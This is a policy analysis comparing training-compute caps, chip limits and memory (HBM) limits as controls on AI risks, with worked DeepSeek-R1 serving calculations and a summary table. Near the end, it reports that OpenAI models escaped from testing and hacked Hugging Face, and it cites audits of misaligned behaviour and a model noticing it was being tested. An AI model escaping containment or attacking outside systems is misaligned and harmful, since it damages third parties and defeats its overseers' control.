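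The assumption that frontier models take more than 10^26 operations to train has weakened. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 as their threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25.

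In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on counting compute, since unmonitored clusters might already be big enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a statement about "most" models allows for the strongest ones to have used more compute. Nesov guessed that if Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, methods developed since then would let a developer match it with about 10^26 FLOP.

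Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 about fifteen months later. Small developers may gain less. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones.

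Training FLOP is also hard to check. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Inspectors can at least measure the memory on a chip.

Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A cap on a single training run misses most of the experiments, while a limit on hardware covers everything the hardware does. But that supports limiting hardware in general, rather than memory specifically. Memory, like compute, is an imperfect guide to capability, because a smaller model can match a larger one while using less memory.

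### DeepSeek-R1 on three servers

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This later stage would have needed twice as much compute as V3's training to bring the total to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

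R1's weights take up about 670 GB, and each user with a 32,000-token text adds about 1 GB of cache, according to Saxena, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *BOOST*. The most users that one server can hold is therefore:

users = (server memory − 670 GB) ÷ 1 GB

| Server | Memory | H100-equivalents | Left after the weights | Most users with 32,000-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 8 | Weights do not fit | 0 |
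| Eight H20s | 768 GB | about 1.2 | 98 GB | 98 |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 8 | 458 GB | 458 |

A rule based on the number of chips treats the three servers alike, while one based on computing speed ranks the H20 server far below the H100 server, although only the H20 server can run the model.

These are upper limits, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. If a tenth of the total memory is set aside for serving software, the H20 server has room for 21 users and the H200 server for 345. With texts of 128,000 tokens, each cache grows to about 4 GB, and the original limits, with no memory set aside, fall to 24 and 114 users. Storing the weights in 4 bits would halve their size to about 335 GB, and the H100 server would then have room for 305 users. Two H100 servers that share one set of 8-bit weights could hold 610.

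The calculation also leaves out speed. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, points out that DeepSeek's compressed attention makes work on short and medium-length texts limited less by memory and more by arithmetic. The H20's processor is slow at arithmetic, so a server with 98 users might respond to them slowly.

### Many copies of a finished model at work

Some harms, such as fraud or attempts to break into many computer systems at once, grow with the number of copies of a model at work. Somala adds that a country with more capacity for inference can run more automated AI researchers in parallel. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it.

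Once training ends, a training-compute cap has no effect on how many conversations an operator can run at once. Memory limits that number because every conversation needs its own cache. Suppose an operator runs R1 on 100,000 chips, with each group of 64 sharing one set of weights. H100s would have room for about 7 million conversations of 32,000 tokens, H20s for 8.6 million and H200s for 13 million.

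A limit on the number of chips therefore already achieves much of what a memory limit would, though it would be off by a factor of about two if the owner switched from H100s to H200s. A limit based on H100-equivalents does worse, because it would allow about 669,000 H20s in place of 100,000 H100s. Those H20s would have room for 57 million conversations, although each conversation would run more slowly because the total arithmetic would be the same.

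Ord points out that longer reasoning reduces the number of copies. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks. A state worried about mass use could then rely partly on the cost of running the model to limit such use, until better software or more chips lowered that cost.

### Long reasoning at run time

A model can often solve a harder problem if it writes a longer chain of reasoning or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ord reports that ten times as much inference on a task often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, and suggests a rule of thumb, in which "orders of magnitude" means factors of ten:

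effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP while staying below every current threshold.

The rule has limits because extra inference helps most on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving well before inference compute has grown by a factor of 10,000. But that ceiling has been rising. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

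*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none contained a duty that depends on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance. Ord sees a difficulty with this, because current thresholds apply to a model, while one that included inference would depend on how each person used the model. Ord's alternative is a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning.

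A memory limit avoids the problem because it applies to hardware, so nobody has to know how long a model's reasoning runs. Memory also matters more for long reasoning than for ordinary chat, because long reasoning builds up a large cache.

But the limit controls the speed of reasoning, not its length. At 40 tokens per second, a million tokens of reasoning take about seven hours. With half the memory bandwidth, they take up to fourteen, which would matter little to someone who needs a single answer. The delay matters more to an operator who runs thousands of such jobs or is short of time, such as an attacker trying to exploit a security flaw before the target fixes it.

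### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training. Kaplan compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had the same loss. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, according to 凤凰网's report on Kaplan's charts.

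A training-compute cap can cover this stage, and SB 53 does count later fine-tuning, but the cap may leave a lot of room for it. V3 was 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the EU threshold of 10^25. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so DeepSeek could have generated and trained on about 23 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, more than were used in V3's pre-training. Attention takes additional operations, which could cut that figure by more than half for long attempts, but it would still be very large.

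FLOP totals also understate the hardware involved, because memory usually limits how fast a model generates its attempts. Somala estimates that chips run at about 10% of their peak arithmetic speed while generating tokens and 30 to 50% while training. A month of generation on a chip therefore adds only a fifth to a third as many FLOP to the total as a month of pre-training.

Limiting memory would slow reinforcement learning more than pre-training. A limit on the number of chips would also slow reinforcement learning, though less evenly, because a developer could choose chips with more memory. Neither limit would stop a large company, which already owns far more memory than one reinforcement-learning run needs.

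A limit on memory capacity favours small models, so it could have the same side effect as a limit on pre-training alone. Kaplan warns that a pre-training limit would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

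### Running stolen or openly released weights

Once a model's weights are published or stolen, whoever has a copy doesn't need to train the model. A training threshold can help before then, because a law can require developers above it to protect their weights, but it doesn't restrict the person who runs the copy. Ansari points out that controls at cloud companies don't reach people who use their own hardware either, and that fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards.

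Whoever obtains a model's weights still needs enough hardware to run it. Ord argues that stolen weights lose value as inference grows, because the thief saves only the cost of training and still has to pay to run the model. Scarce memory would raise the cost of running it.

A single H20 or H200 server from the table can run a copy of R1. Both have less memory than the 1,280 GB at which Rahman would require owners to register, so either owner could run the model without notifying anyone. To catch a single copy, the threshold would have to be below 670 GB, or below 335 GB if the thief stored the weights in 4 bits. A threshold below 335 GB would also cover an ordinary server with eight H100s, and many universities and small companies would then have to register.

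A thief willing to accept slower output could also keep part of the model in ordinary memory. Saxena and colleagues found that throughput fell to about a fifth when a model no longer fit in HBM and Nvidia's software fetched the missing data on demand. Their machine had an unusually fast link to ordinary memory, so most servers would slow down more, but the model would still run.

Memory limits are more useful against someone who wants to run stolen weights on a large scale. A criminal group that wanted to run 100,000 copies of R1 at once, each with 32,000 tokens of text, would need at least 100,000 GB for the caches alone, which is the memory of more than 700 H200s. A purchase of that size is easier to notice, but the group could rent the chips instead, and a state could use data centres it already has.

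### Domestic production of AI chips

A country that makes its own AI chips can escape any limit that works through foreign suppliers. A training-compute cap in Europe or California does not prevent this. Nor does a ban on selling finished chips, which may give local manufacturers more customers.

A shortage of memory can limit AI chip production even when processor dies are available. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor dies in 2025, or 170 to 180 times after allowing for defective chips. For HBM, the estimated ratio was 3,090 because China made almost none. Huawei kept producing chips that year by using memory it had stockpiled.

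IFP expected the HBM ratio to fall to 70 in 2026 as Chinese production grew. If the gap in processors stayed near its 2025 level, processors would then be scarcer than memory. Patel and colleagues expected memory to remain the tighter limit. The forecasts differ mainly over how many working processors Chinese factories can make, and neither Huawei nor its suppliers publish that number.

On either view, a control on separate HBM stacks is the only one of the three kinds of limit that affects domestic production, and only while local memory makers are behind.

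### Objections to memory limits

All leading AI chips contain both processor dies and HBM, as IFP notes, so a limit on chips also limits memory. A limit based only on compute can still miss differences in memory, because the ratio of memory to compute varies between chips. Nvidia's planned B30A would have had the same ratio as the B300, with one die and four stacks instead of two dies and eight stacks, and half the performance. But for the same computing speed, H20s have about eight times as much memory as H100s. A chip limit can account for this by including a memory figure, as the US rule of January 2026 does. A separate memory control is needed mainly for stacks that have not yet been joined to a processor.

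Another objection is that software keeps reducing the memory a model needs. Saxena and colleagues raised throughput by an average of 31% by letting a chip read from the server's ordinary memory and its HBM at the same time. Most of the gain came from the extra capacity, which a limit on HBM would not cover. Somala argues more broadly that if China had a fifteenth of America's hardware but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference.

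The calculation assumes that American companies could not adopt the same methods, although DeepSeek published them. Somala says R1 costs about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1 and bases the efficiency figure on that difference, so the figure compares two models, not two countries. Better software weakens training-compute caps as well as every limit on hardware, so regulators would have to revise a memory threshold regularly. But if both sides have similar software, the side with more memory can still run more AI.

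A harder objection to answer is that a memory limit restricts dangerous and harmless requests alike. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one good answer, which a slow chip can supply. A memory limit also does not prevent accidents inside the companies that own the most hardware. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A memory limit would have prevented the hack only if it had been too low for OpenAI to run those models at all. These dangers call for secure testing and for safeguards in the model or the service.

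Small models fall outside both kinds of limit. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, gives the small model some of the large one's ability. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in most controls on inference. Memory limits help only while a dangerous ability requires a large model or the danger comes from running a great many small ones. If algorithms keep improving at anything like sixfold a year, that period could be short for any particular ability.

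Finally, much of the burden would fall on ordinary users. HBM is already scarce, and the same stacks serve doctors, students and programmers as well as people with harmful plans. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) raises a similar objection to export controls, which slow everything a chip does. It suggests chips that run at full speed and slow down only when necessary, but such mechanisms are still mostly proposals.

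In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting what companies do with their hardware instead of how much they have. Each company would disclose how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosure. The company would then move capacity away from research that makes AI more capable. In their illustration, such research falls from 64% of the total to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Under a memory cap, the company would decide for itself how to divide its capacity, and it might well cut back on customers first to protect its research. The weakness of their plan is that auditors need detailed access to the company's records, which a rival state is unlikely to grant.

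The burden is much lighter if owners above the limit only have to register or report their memory. They could keep using it as before, and inspectors would learn where the largest stocks are. But registration alone does not reduce how much AI anyone can run.

The table compares the limits for each risk. "Chip limit" means a limit on the number of finished chips or on their total computing speed.

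| Risk | Training-compute cap | Chip limit | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies of a finished model | No effect after training | Strong if chips are alike, weaker if owners can choose chips with more memory | Strong |
| Long reasoning at run time | Does not count it | Slows it | Slows it, most of all for long texts and many users |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts it, but understates the hardware it uses | Slows it | Slows the writing of attempts, but large developers have memory to spare |
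| Stolen or released weights | No effect once the weights are out | Weak for one copy, stronger for thousands | Weak for one copy, stronger for thousands |
| Domestic chip production | No effect | No effect | Strong while local HBM is scarce, if it covers separate stacks |
| One dangerous request | Only if it keeps a developer from training the model | Almost none | Almost none |
| Small models on consumer hardware | No effect | Almost none | Almost none |
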